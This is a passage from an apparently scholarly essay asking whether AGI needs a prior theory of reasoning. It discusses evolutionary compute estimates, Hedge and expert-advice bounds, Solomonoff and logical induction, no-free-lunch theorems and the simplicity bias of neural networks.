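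## Evolution as a precedent, and its limits

People may owe most of their abilities to culture, but evolution built the brains that made culture possible, and it did so without understanding anything. Many people take this as proof that AGI needs no theory of reasoning. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence.
2. Evolution has no theory of induction, counterfactuals or logic.
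3. So general intelligence can come about without anyone having such a theory in advance.
4. Whatever evolution did blindly, engineers can do too, and faster.
5. So engineers can build an AGI without first solving the foundational problems.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a shorter version. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, we can do it within centuries. Evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should get there much sooner. He notes several possible objections, including that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Only the last two have much support among scientists, and both turn out to matter.

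Chalmers does not mention theories of reasoning, but his optimism is hard to reconcile with steps 2 and 3. People are supposed to do better than evolution because they can think ahead, and working out a theory of induction is one way of thinking ahead. Anyone who wants to reach step 5 has to explain which other advantage the engineers will use.

Step 3 is also easy to overstate. Evolution shows that a builder can do without the theory, but the people it produced do handle the three problems somehow. For example, they avoid falling anvils and take the ten-dollar bill. Evolution also had the advantage of testing every brain in the real world, where the brain was a physical object that could be destroyed. An animal with AIXI's blind spot about its own body would have left few descendants. A network that learns from text cannot damage its own hardware by predicting the next word wrongly, so those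 errors don't train it to recognize that its hardware can be destroyed. It might still learn this from what people have written.

### The price of running evolution again

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments that are usually made together. The first is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. The second, which doesn't specify a method, is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not extremely hard, so clever people will probably solve it.

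A rerun has a price, which Shulman and Bostrom estimate from the number of neurons. There are about $10^{19}$ insects alive. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, that would make $10^{24}$, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. They then imagine simulating a billion years of evolution in one year. Simulating a neuron for one second might take a single operation, in a crude model that lumps many neurons together, or about ten billion in a very detailed one. At the detailed end,

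$$10^{25} \text{ neurons} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{10} = 10^{44} \text{ operations per second,}$$

kept up for a year. They give $10^{31}$ for the crude end, although their own figures seem to multiply to about $10^{34}$. The fastest computer of the time managed $10^{16}$. At the rate of progress they assumed, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would add fifteen zeros and only just reach the bottom of their range. The neuron count may be somewhat high. *How many neurons are there?*, a 2018 estimate that Paul Christiano commissioned, puts the total at $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$.

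In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total number of operations instead of a speed. She assumed that our average ancestor, over the whole history of nervous systems, was about as clever as a nematode worm, that its brain performed about $10^4$ operations a second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any one time. The period from the first neurons to humans is very roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, so

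$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations.}$$

Simulating Shulman and Bostrom's crude neurons at $10^{34}$ operations a second for a year would take about $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations, which nearly agrees with Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined Cotra's calculation in 2023, say it was one of six biological frameworks in a report on how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020.

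Cotra treated $10^{41}$ as a ceiling and expected the real requirement to be many orders of magnitude lower, with good reason. Evolution was not directed toward intelligence. Much of the selection involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Intelligence also requires energy and slows an animal's growth, so selection often worked against it. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste might save 5, 10, or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing among these numbers.

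But the computation required could exceed $10^{41}$, because that figure counts only what happened inside nervous systems. A programmer would also have to simulate the rest of the world, which already existed when evolution began. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation would need much realism. They suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning, which would take far less computation than a copy of the Cambrian sea. This is plausible for abstract reasoning but less plausible for naturalized induction, because the physical machinery of the creature's own mind is the easiest thing to leave out of a simplified world.

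### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) thinks calculations of this kind are worthless for predicting when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues with a series of forecasters, some of whose lines he invents. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will appear once computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that brains and computers use both energy and computation in completely different ways, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

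He had seen a similar figure, around $10^{43}$, on the Internet in about 2006, and says he dismissed it at once as ridiculously large. He reasoned that evolution appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind, and that because knowledge tends to accumulate, somebody was bound to find a method that needed less computation. He did not foresee that gradient descent would be that method. Since an estimate based on evolution would predictably be too high, it is a poor basis for a central estimate.

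Cotra's defenders answer that the evolution figure was meant as an upper limit, which can be far too high and still be true. That seems fair for this one number. But the report as a whole gave a median date of 2050, which depended partly on the assumption that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years. From 2012 to 2023, halving at that rate gives a gain of between 13 and 45 times. The estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain was 22,000 times. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment, credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom and finds that most of the assumptions people attacked have held up, but concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

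### A gap of fifteen orders of magnitude

We can now compare evolution's computation with the computation used to train actual systems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

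Cotra's figure for evolution is at least $10^{15}$ times the computation used in such a training run. So a system that writes software and proves theorems can be built with far less computation than evolution used, and Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, also cites Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computation. One would expect that too from Yudkowsky's argument.

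Claude learned from text that evolved brains had written, so its training data already contained the results of evolution and several thousand years of culture. The $10^{26}$ figure also covers only one successful run, leaving out failed experiments, earlier models and the thinking of the researchers who worked out what to run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient descent is a million billion times better than evolution at producing intelligence. It also doesn't show whether these models have general intelligence in the full sense or only a large part of what it does.

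Training Claude seems to take far less computation than evolution did, but more than a person uses in growing up. Cotra's report estimates that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Thirty years is about $10^{9}$ seconds, so growing up takes about $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of a training run of $10^{26}$. Which comparison to use depends on what evolution was searching for.

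### A learner or an adult?

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against likening natural selection to gradient descent and the brain to a trained network. The analogy compares two cases that each involve a pair of algorithms. When a network learns to play Pac-Man, the network chooses moves based on the pixels, and a learning algorithm keeps editing the network so that the moves improve. In the history of the brain, the brain turns sensations into actions, and natural selection edits the brain's design.

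Byrnes thinks this is a mismatch. A genome specifies something that can learn algebra and English but contains neither, as advocates of the universal learning machine also stress. He expects an AGI to be a learner in the same sense, able to read a book and understand the subject better afterwards. On this view, evolution corresponds to the invention of a learning algorithm, and a childhood corresponds to a training run. People invented, understood and programmed all the learning algorithms in common use, without finding any of them by automatic search. Byrnes therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm of an AGI as well.

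If he is right, step 4 of the argument is in doubt, because the engineers will be trying to produce intelligence by a different method from evolution's. A blind search worked once, but that tells us little about how well their method will work.

One critic complained that the essay ignored Sutton's Bitter Lesson and the proposals of Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who wants a search to produce the network's structure, learning rule and training tasks. Byrnes's evidence is a record of what has happened so far. Computer vision once had a similar record, since people designed the useful features by hand for decades before networks learned better ones.

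Another reply is that gradient descent might give a network a way of learning that nobody programmed, as seems to happen in people. Whatever basic rule adjusts the connections in a brain gives a child the ability to learn from language, and the child then uses that ability to learn nearly everything else. Byrnes answered that what a learner already knows always affects how it learns, and that even gradient descent takes a different step from a different starting point. He did not regard this effect as the case he was arguing against. Language models give the reply some support, since they can pick up an invented rule from a few examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. Byrnes accepts this in his later argument about frozen weights, but he doubts that this sort of learning can continue for the equivalent of years.

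Even if Byrnes is completely right, it would not follow that the foundational problems must be solved first. The people who invented today's learning algorithms knew what each step did and roughly why it helped. They needed calculus to work out how a network should change its weights, but they did not need an account of how a reasoner should model a world that contains it. AGI could likewise require a great deal of human design without drawing on a theory of logical counterfactuals.

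### Designs that evolution can reach

Hanson, writing about how an evolved brain could become general, proposes that a loose toolbox of modules evolves more easily than a tight design. Some invented numbers show why this might be. Suppose a useful change to any given part appears in one birth in a thousand. In a loose toolbox, each part works more or less alone, so the change helps at once and spreads. In a tight design, the change might help only if two other parts change to match. All three changes would then have to appear in the same animal, which happens about once in a billion births, because selection doesn't preserve a useless change just because it would be useful later. Eurisko's random edits failed on long pieces of code for much the same reason.

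If evolution reaches toolboxes most easily, and evolution produced us, then a toolbox is probably enough for general intelligence. But finding a toolbox in the human mind is weak evidence that no tighter and better design exists, because evolution would have had little chance of reaching one. Minsky looked for neat principles in the mind and found none, but that may be due more to natural selection than to the nature of intelligence.

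Engineers have more freedom than evolution because they can redesign several parts together. Gradient descent also changes all of a network's parameters at once, each in a direction that should help given the current values of the others, so there is less reason to expect loosely connected designs from it. Evolution can also easily produce something other than a toolbox of heuristics by copying one part many times, which may be how the cortex came to have so many similar units.

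### Luck that nobody could notice

So far the argument has assumed that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could know this. They describe two possible worlds. In one, workable designs for intelligence are common, a smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and most planets with life end up with something like people. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. In both worlds, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we seem to learn nothing about which world we are in from the fact that it evolved here.

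Whether it tells us nothing depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this set-up, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. Did the coin land heads or tails?

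- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers there are, or at least all those of some relevant kind. Before you look at your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads made a low number certain, whereas tails gave it a chance of 10 in 1,000. So the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads.
- The self-indication assumption says, in addition, that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so you start at 100 to 1 for tails. The low room number then shifts the odds back by the same factor, and you end up undecided.

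On the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The easy world contains about $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us, so the assumption multiplies its odds against the hard world by that factor. Even if all the biological evidence made the hard world a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepted the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Most people would probably take this as a reason to doubt the assumption. Another odd result is that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it.

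On the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, so we have to look at the details of the evolutionary record. The selection effect guarantees only that each necessary step happened at least once among our own ancestors, not that anything happened twice or on another branch. Suppose we initially consider two views equally likely, one that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours and the other that it evolves on all of them. Our existence did not depend on bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second view a hundred times as likely as the first.

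Evolution apparently got from simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use several times, including in octopuses, crows and elephants, so that stretch can't have required an extremely unlikely event. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still developed good memories, visual signals and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

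This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same source, and nervous systems may have evolved only once, so we can't tell from these cases whether that step took luck. The common ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, just as very different eyes all rely on the same family of light-sensitive proteins. An octopus may also be clever by some method that does not scale up, as a chess program is. Most importantly, no other line reached human level. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to get there may prevent any others, since humans have taken over the niche and driven many species extinct. That could explain why there are no other examples, but humans are still the only one. Convergent evolution therefore provides no evidence about the stretch from crow to human, where Ruthenis puts the threshold for general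 planning.

### Clues from the clock

The timing of our evolution gives a little more evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. If it typically evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer than planets stay habitable, it would evolve on only a few of them, always within their habitable lifetimes and sometimes late, as it did here. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

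The same reasoning also limits how much luck could have been involved. Hanson compares the problem to picking several locks in an hour by trial and error, where we hear only about the people who succeed. Those people would spend perhaps twenty minutes on a lock whether it normally takes a hundred hours or a million years. So the time spent on a hard step is very weak evidence of how hard it was. We can still estimate roughly how many hard steps there were from the time left over at the end, because successful runs with more hard steps tend to finish closer to the deadline.

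Suppose intelligence needs $n$ steps in a row, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet lasts. The chance of completing them all within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so we appeared about four fifths of the way through. Of all the planets that succeed eventually, the fraction that succeed this early is

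$$\left(\frac{t_{\text{so far}}}{t_{\text{total}}}\right)^n \approx 0.8^n.$$

That probability is an unremarkable 21% with seven hard steps, but about one in five billion with a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, with ordinary natural selection producing the changes between them. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the model also makes it very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

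A single improbable step may be enough to matter in the dispute about foundations, because if general intelligence depends on one compact method, finding that method would look like such a step. The model also leaves out dead ends. An early type of nervous system might evolve easily, fill every niche and never lead to anything more intelligent, and planets where this happened would have no observers. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though they can scrap a design and start again more easily than evolution can.

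Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but is still consistent with extreme difficulty. They think the evolutionary argument should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. Trained neural networks are less biased evidence in one respect. We would be here to observe them whether or not they worked, so our existence doesn't lead us to overestimate their success.

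### What the precedent proves

Evolution comes very close to showing that AGI is possible without a prior theory, given unlimited time and computation. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in $10^{1000}$, it arose on this one without a theory, and a large enough search would produce it again. The only reason to disagree would be a belief that evolution had help from outside the laws of physics. Yudkowsky himself relies on the example of the human brain when he says that somebody will eventually build AGI.

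The case that the project is feasible has to rest mainly on what engineers have actually built. Simply rerunning evolution would take too much computation unless we could reduce the amount needed, and nobody can estimate how far it could be reduced. The looser argument, that the problem cannot be so very hard if evolution solved it, needs a separate reason to think that engineers are good at this kind of problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if this reason is strong enough, we can leave evolution out of the argument, because we would then expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve.

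Evolution is a discouraging precedent for trusting a machine to pursue exactly what it was rewarded for. For billions of years, natural selection rewarded leaving descendants, yet it eventually produced humans, who invented contraception. People want food, sex, company and status, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably and now often don't. Evolution also continued even though most of the species it produced went extinct, so it never depended on any of them being trustworthy in advance.

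## How far selecting among heuristics can replace a prior

In evolution, worse designs die out. A machine with thousands of heuristics has to select among them faster than that, and at first it has no record of how well each one works. A Bayesian reasoner would start with a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before any evidence comes in. Some selection rules seem to need no prior and still have a mathematical guarantee.

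### Following the experts

In the standard problem, a learner has $N$ "experts", which may be people, programs or rules of thumb. In each round it follows one of them and then sees how much every expert lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert over those rounds. The theory assumes nothing about where the losses come from.

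Following the expert with the best record so far can fail badly, though *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it perhaps the simplest approach. Suppose one of two experts starts half a point ahead, and in every round the leader loses a full point while the other loses nothing. The lead changes every round, so each expert loses about half the time, while anyone who follows the leader loses every time.

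Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published a better rule, Hedge, in 1997. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives it in five lines:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 5 in every round.
3. Pick an expert at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow it.
4. Take the loss that this expert suffers.
5. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's own loss in this round.

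The number $\eta$ sets how much a loss lowers an expert's weight. If $\eta$ is 0.7, a full loss roughly halves it. With three experts, one of whom is wrong in the first round, the weights become 1, 1 and 0.5, so the chance of following the mistaken expert next time falls from 33% to 20%. Hedge also avoids the trap above. The two experts' weights stay close together, so it follows each about half the time and loses about half the rounds.

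The guarantee comes from watching the total weight. It starts at $N$, and in each round it shrinks at least as fast as the learner's expected loss dictates, apart from a small correction. At the end, the total is still at least as large as the weight of the best expert alone. If $L$ is the learner's expected total loss and $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss, then

$$N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8} \;\geq\; e^{-\eta L^*}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L - L^* \;\leq\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

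A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner is slow to drop bad experts. A large $\eta$ makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to bad luck. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives the bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire:

$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

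Over 10,000 rounds, a learner's expected loss with 1,000 heuristics is at most about 186 more than that of the best heuristic. With 1,000,000 heuristics, the limit is about 263. So adding 999,000 heuristics, most of which may be worthless, raises the limit by about 77.

This is very encouraging for people who want to accumulate heuristics. Tooby thought a bundle of specialised programs needs some way to work out which of them to trust, and Hedge provides one that requires no prior knowledge of the subject. It can also learn to weight heuristics differently in different situations. Suppose the 10,000 rounds divide evenly into ten recognisable kinds of situation, and the learner runs a separate copy of Hedge for each. The ten limits add up to about 588, but the learner is now being compared with the best heuristic for each kind of situation, which may be much better than any single heuristic.

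However, Hedge doesn't invent heuristics, and it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best one it is given. If the best of a million heuristics performs badly, so will Hedge. The learner also has to find out how every heuristic did in every round, so the work grows in proportion to $N$, even though the regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

The amount of computation matters most when a problem needs several heuristics in a row. A set of 1,000 heuristics can form $10^{30}$ different chains of ten. If each chain counts as an expert, the limit on regret is again only about 588, but a computer that checked a billion chains per second would need about 30 trillion years for one round. Errors also build up along a chain. Valiant's *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of rules that are each 90% accurate, from which a conclusion might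 be guaranteed only 80% accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a chain of ten such rules has no guarantee.

### Solomonoff induction is a weighted heap of predictors

Two changes turn this scheme into Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weighs every program by its length. First, the experts give probabilities, and each expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With $\eta$ set to 1, line 5 of Hedge then multiplies each weight by that probability, which is Bayes's rule. Second, the learner averages the experts' predictions by weight instead of picking one expert at random.

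Second, the starting weights may differ. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that one can regard them as a prior over the experts, and that it makes sense to give more weight to an expert one already trusts. Suppose expert $i$ starts with a share $w_i$ of the total. The learner's probability for the whole run of data is a weighted sum, and one term in that sum is $w_i$ times the expert's own probability. The sum is at least as large as this term, so

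$$\text{regret against expert } i \;\leq\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i} \text{ bits.}$$

This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With equal weights it is about 10 bits for 1,000 experts and 20 bits for 1,000,000. If the experts are all the programs a computer can run, and a program of length $\ell$ starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, the learner is Solomonoff induction, and the limit is the program's length in bits.

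The standard ideal of reasoning is itself a weighted collection of predictors. Nearly all of them are useless, and none was designed for physics or arithmetic.

The weights still matter. Infinitely many experts can't all have equal positive weights, because the weights would add up to more than one. Some experts must be favoured over others, and Solomonoff's weights favour short programs. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, argues that these weights are the best possible. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is more sceptical. He points out that the method is reliable because every predictor gets some weight, and that it isn't clear what a preference for simplicity adds. That is fair for a learner with unlimited data, but the starting weights matter a lot when data is limited. If the right expert starts with a weight of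 one in $2^{1000}$ rather than one in a thousand, the learner may lose 1,000 bits before catching up with it.

No real machine can use the complete list. Sterkenburg explains this with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s that defeats it. At each step, the next digit is whichever one the predictor gives the lower probability, or either one if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every digit, even though a program that imitates it could predict every digit perfectly.

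Adding that program to the list produces a new predictor, which has a new sequence that defeats it. A collection of heuristics can therefore keep growing but never be complete. The same is true of any method a theorist might design, so Putnam's argument doesn't favour either side.

### A market in mathematical statements

Both schemes need an outcome in every round to score the experts. In mathematics there often isn't one, since a conjecture may go unproved for centuries. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI deal with this by simulating a market.

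A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every statement it has considered, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. In the background, a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. The experts are traders, small programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices.

A trader can profit by noticing that prices are inconsistent, without having an opinion about whether any particular statement is true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of statement A at 20 cents each and ten shares of statement B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. If the prover later shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the trader's shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if nobody ever finds out which one it is.

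A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that the proofs so far allow. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values rise without limit but never fall below some fixed level. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy a share every day and, once the proof is out, gain 50 cents on each share. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its trades on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

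Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist by giving a program that finds them:

1. List all the efficient traders, and on day $n$ consider the first $n$ of them.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows. Nobody knows which budget is right, so use a copy of the trader with one dollar, another with two dollars, and so on.
3. Combine all the copies into one big trader. The copy of trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gets weight $2^{-k-b}$. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the big trader could too.
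4. Search for prices at which the big trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The big trader's possible gains are at most a half, a quarter, an eighth of a dollar and so on, which add up to less than one dollar. It therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

The search in step 4 succeeds because one can raise the price of whatever the big trader wants to buy and lower the price of whatever it wants to sell. At the right prices, the trader stops trading, or buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, where it can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders change continuously with prices.

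Smoothness also handles paradoxical sentences, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true and worth buying, but at 50 cents it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would trade at every price. If it tapers off its orders instead, there is some price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

### What follows, and why nobody can use it

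Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and efficient traders can't exploit it, which are two of the 17, and proved that ten more follow. For instance, the probability of each statement settles down over time, and the final probabilities are fully consistent with one another. The probability of about 10% for distant digits of pi also follows. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, and the price of "this digit is a 7" kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and gain 2 cents per share on average.

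A logical inductor can also predict results before the theorem prover proves them. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of this exists, the prover can confirm each case only by running the program. Traders can use the pattern in the cases confirmed so far. For large enough $n$, the price of the $n$th case is close to one dollar by day $n$, perhaps centuries before the prover reaches it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

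The algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds prices by trying one set after another, and for each set it checks every way the statements might turn out, which is about a billion billion ways for only 60 statements. No one can calculate in general how long the algorithm must run to give good probabilities. If someone could, they could decide whether any statement is a theorem by running the algorithm that long and looking at the price, but logicians proved in the 1930s that no method can do this for all statements.

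### Accumulation or foundations?

People who want to accumulate heuristics can cite this result as support. Logical uncertainty is one of the three foundational problems, and the best answer so far uses a crowd of traders, each of which may bet on only one small pattern. Sensible probabilities emerged from the trading, so nobody had to write one down for every mathematical statement in advance.

People who want the foundations first can answer that a crowd of traders wasn't enough. Somebody had to think of showing the traders the combined prices, limiting their budgets and making their orders smooth, and each of these solves a problem that a naive collection of heuristics would run into. The weights $2^{-k-b}$ are also a kind of prior, since they favour traders near the start of the list. And people who want the foundations first wanted a theory so that they could know what the system will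 eventually do, which the guarantee provides. Garrabrant and colleagues expect practical systems to use heuristics and approximations, but think scientists will find it easier to make these systems reliable if they can relate them to an algorithm that works in principle.

Both readings seem right, because they concern different questions. The result is strong evidence that selection among heuristics could in principle deal with logical uncertainty. It is very little evidence that a system of practical size could do so, since nearly all the proofs concern long-run behavior. It also gives no reason to think that an AGI's builders would need to understand the theorem first, because a trained system might find a rough version of the same method.

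The result leaves other parts of the foundational problems open. A logical inductor can't choose which questions to work on, so it may work on obscure equations when its owner needs to know whether a bridge will hold. An agent choosing between the five and the ten would also need to answer questions with impossible premises, such as what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a logical inductor's ability to answer such questions as interesting but unclear.

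### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to rule out learning without assumptions about the world, yet Hedge seems to do exactly that. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the theorems with an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it turns 0 into.

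Most people would say 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. One of them is

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder. This rule fits the data perfectly and turns 0 into 9. If every rule is equally likely, the examples are no help with new cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that every learning algorithm then does exactly as badly as guessing, which here means being wrong 18 times out of 19.

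This doesn't contradict Hedge's guarantee, which only compares the learner with its experts. In a world without patterns, nearly all the experts do about as well as chance, and so does Hedge. To expect good results, we have to assume something about the list of heuristics rather than the selection rule, namely that at least one heuristic on the list suits the world.

Past experience can't justify the assumption either, because reasoning from old problems to new ones raises the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of evolution. Each creature in a vast population has one of the possible rules for producing a number each day, and it survives the day only if its number matches that day's actual number. If all rules were equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive three days will survive the fourth, so three days of selection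 haven't improved their chances. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution could do better because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to favour predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short instruction can obtain them from the information already at hand. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can obtain the text with the instruction "text of Hamlet", but someone without a copy might need an instruction that includes every word of the play. They prove that if Solomonoff induction has access to all the background information, another predictor can beat it substantially only if its code contains further information about the data. For example, a program that contained next year's football results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program now.

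This makes the choice of prior look less arbitrary, but it gives engineers little practical help. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if one picks a suitable universal computer. Telling engineers to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out no predictor they could run. He thinks they should ask which kinds of data their methods suit.

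### The preference built into neural networks

Neural networks appear to have a useful prior that nobody wrote down. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random, without training it, and looked at which yes-or-no rule it computed. Simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a rule fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its description after a standard kind of file compression, so a rule whose description is ten bits shorter turns up about a thousand times as often. The preference stayed much the same when the researchers drew the random weights in other ways.

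*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that language models are also biased towards simplicity: even GPT models with random weights tend towards sequences that a short formula can generate. One possible reason, which Ebtekar and colleagues take from earlier work, is that a surprisingly large share of a wide network's possible settings compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. Training can strengthen this bias. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice, is already a very strong prior in favour of short programs.

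Anyone who hopes to get AGI from training can therefore answer the no-free-lunch theorem without a theory of induction. They need a learner whose inductive bias suits the world, and they can find one by testing many. Researchers have done roughly this. Valiant describes transformers as the winners of a decades-long competition between heuristic learning algorithms, which in effect selected among priors.

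It is less clear why the winner works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that older theory defined simplicity for whole classes of models and proved that it leads to success on new data. Newer accounts define simplicity for individual models, and nobody has proved the same for them. The paper also describes evidence that networks with one very common component are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. If so, these networks are biased toward a particular kind of simplicity that happens to fit images. Ebtekar and colleagues think the best current systems may roughly approximate universal induction, whereas Sterkenburg doubts that comparing one compression method with Solomonoff's ideal explains anything.

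Sterkenburg's caution seems right for anyone who wants to know when a network will fail. It matters less to someone who only wants to build a capable network, since a prior that works on nearly all the available tests is useful even if nobody can explain it.

### When the world reacts

Hedge needs the loss that every expert would have incurred. This is easy to calculate for weather forecasters because the rain doesn't depend on the forecast, but an agent that acts sees only the result of the action it took. Researchers have rules for this harder case, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found a problem with how the performance of such rules is measured.

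Imagine a shopkeeper who cheats the first customer, after which the whole town stays away. On every later day, no price would have sold anything, so the shopkeeper couldn't have done better that day by choosing differently. The ordinary regret is about zero, yet an honest shopkeeper would have had customers all year. Ordinary regret changes one day's action and keeps the rest of the history as it was. Arora and colleagues define policy regret, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had acted differently from the start. If $f_t$ is the loss on day $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far, the two comparisons with a fixed action $y$ are

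$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t} f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y), \qquad \text{policy: } \sum_{t} f_t(y, \dots, y, y).$$

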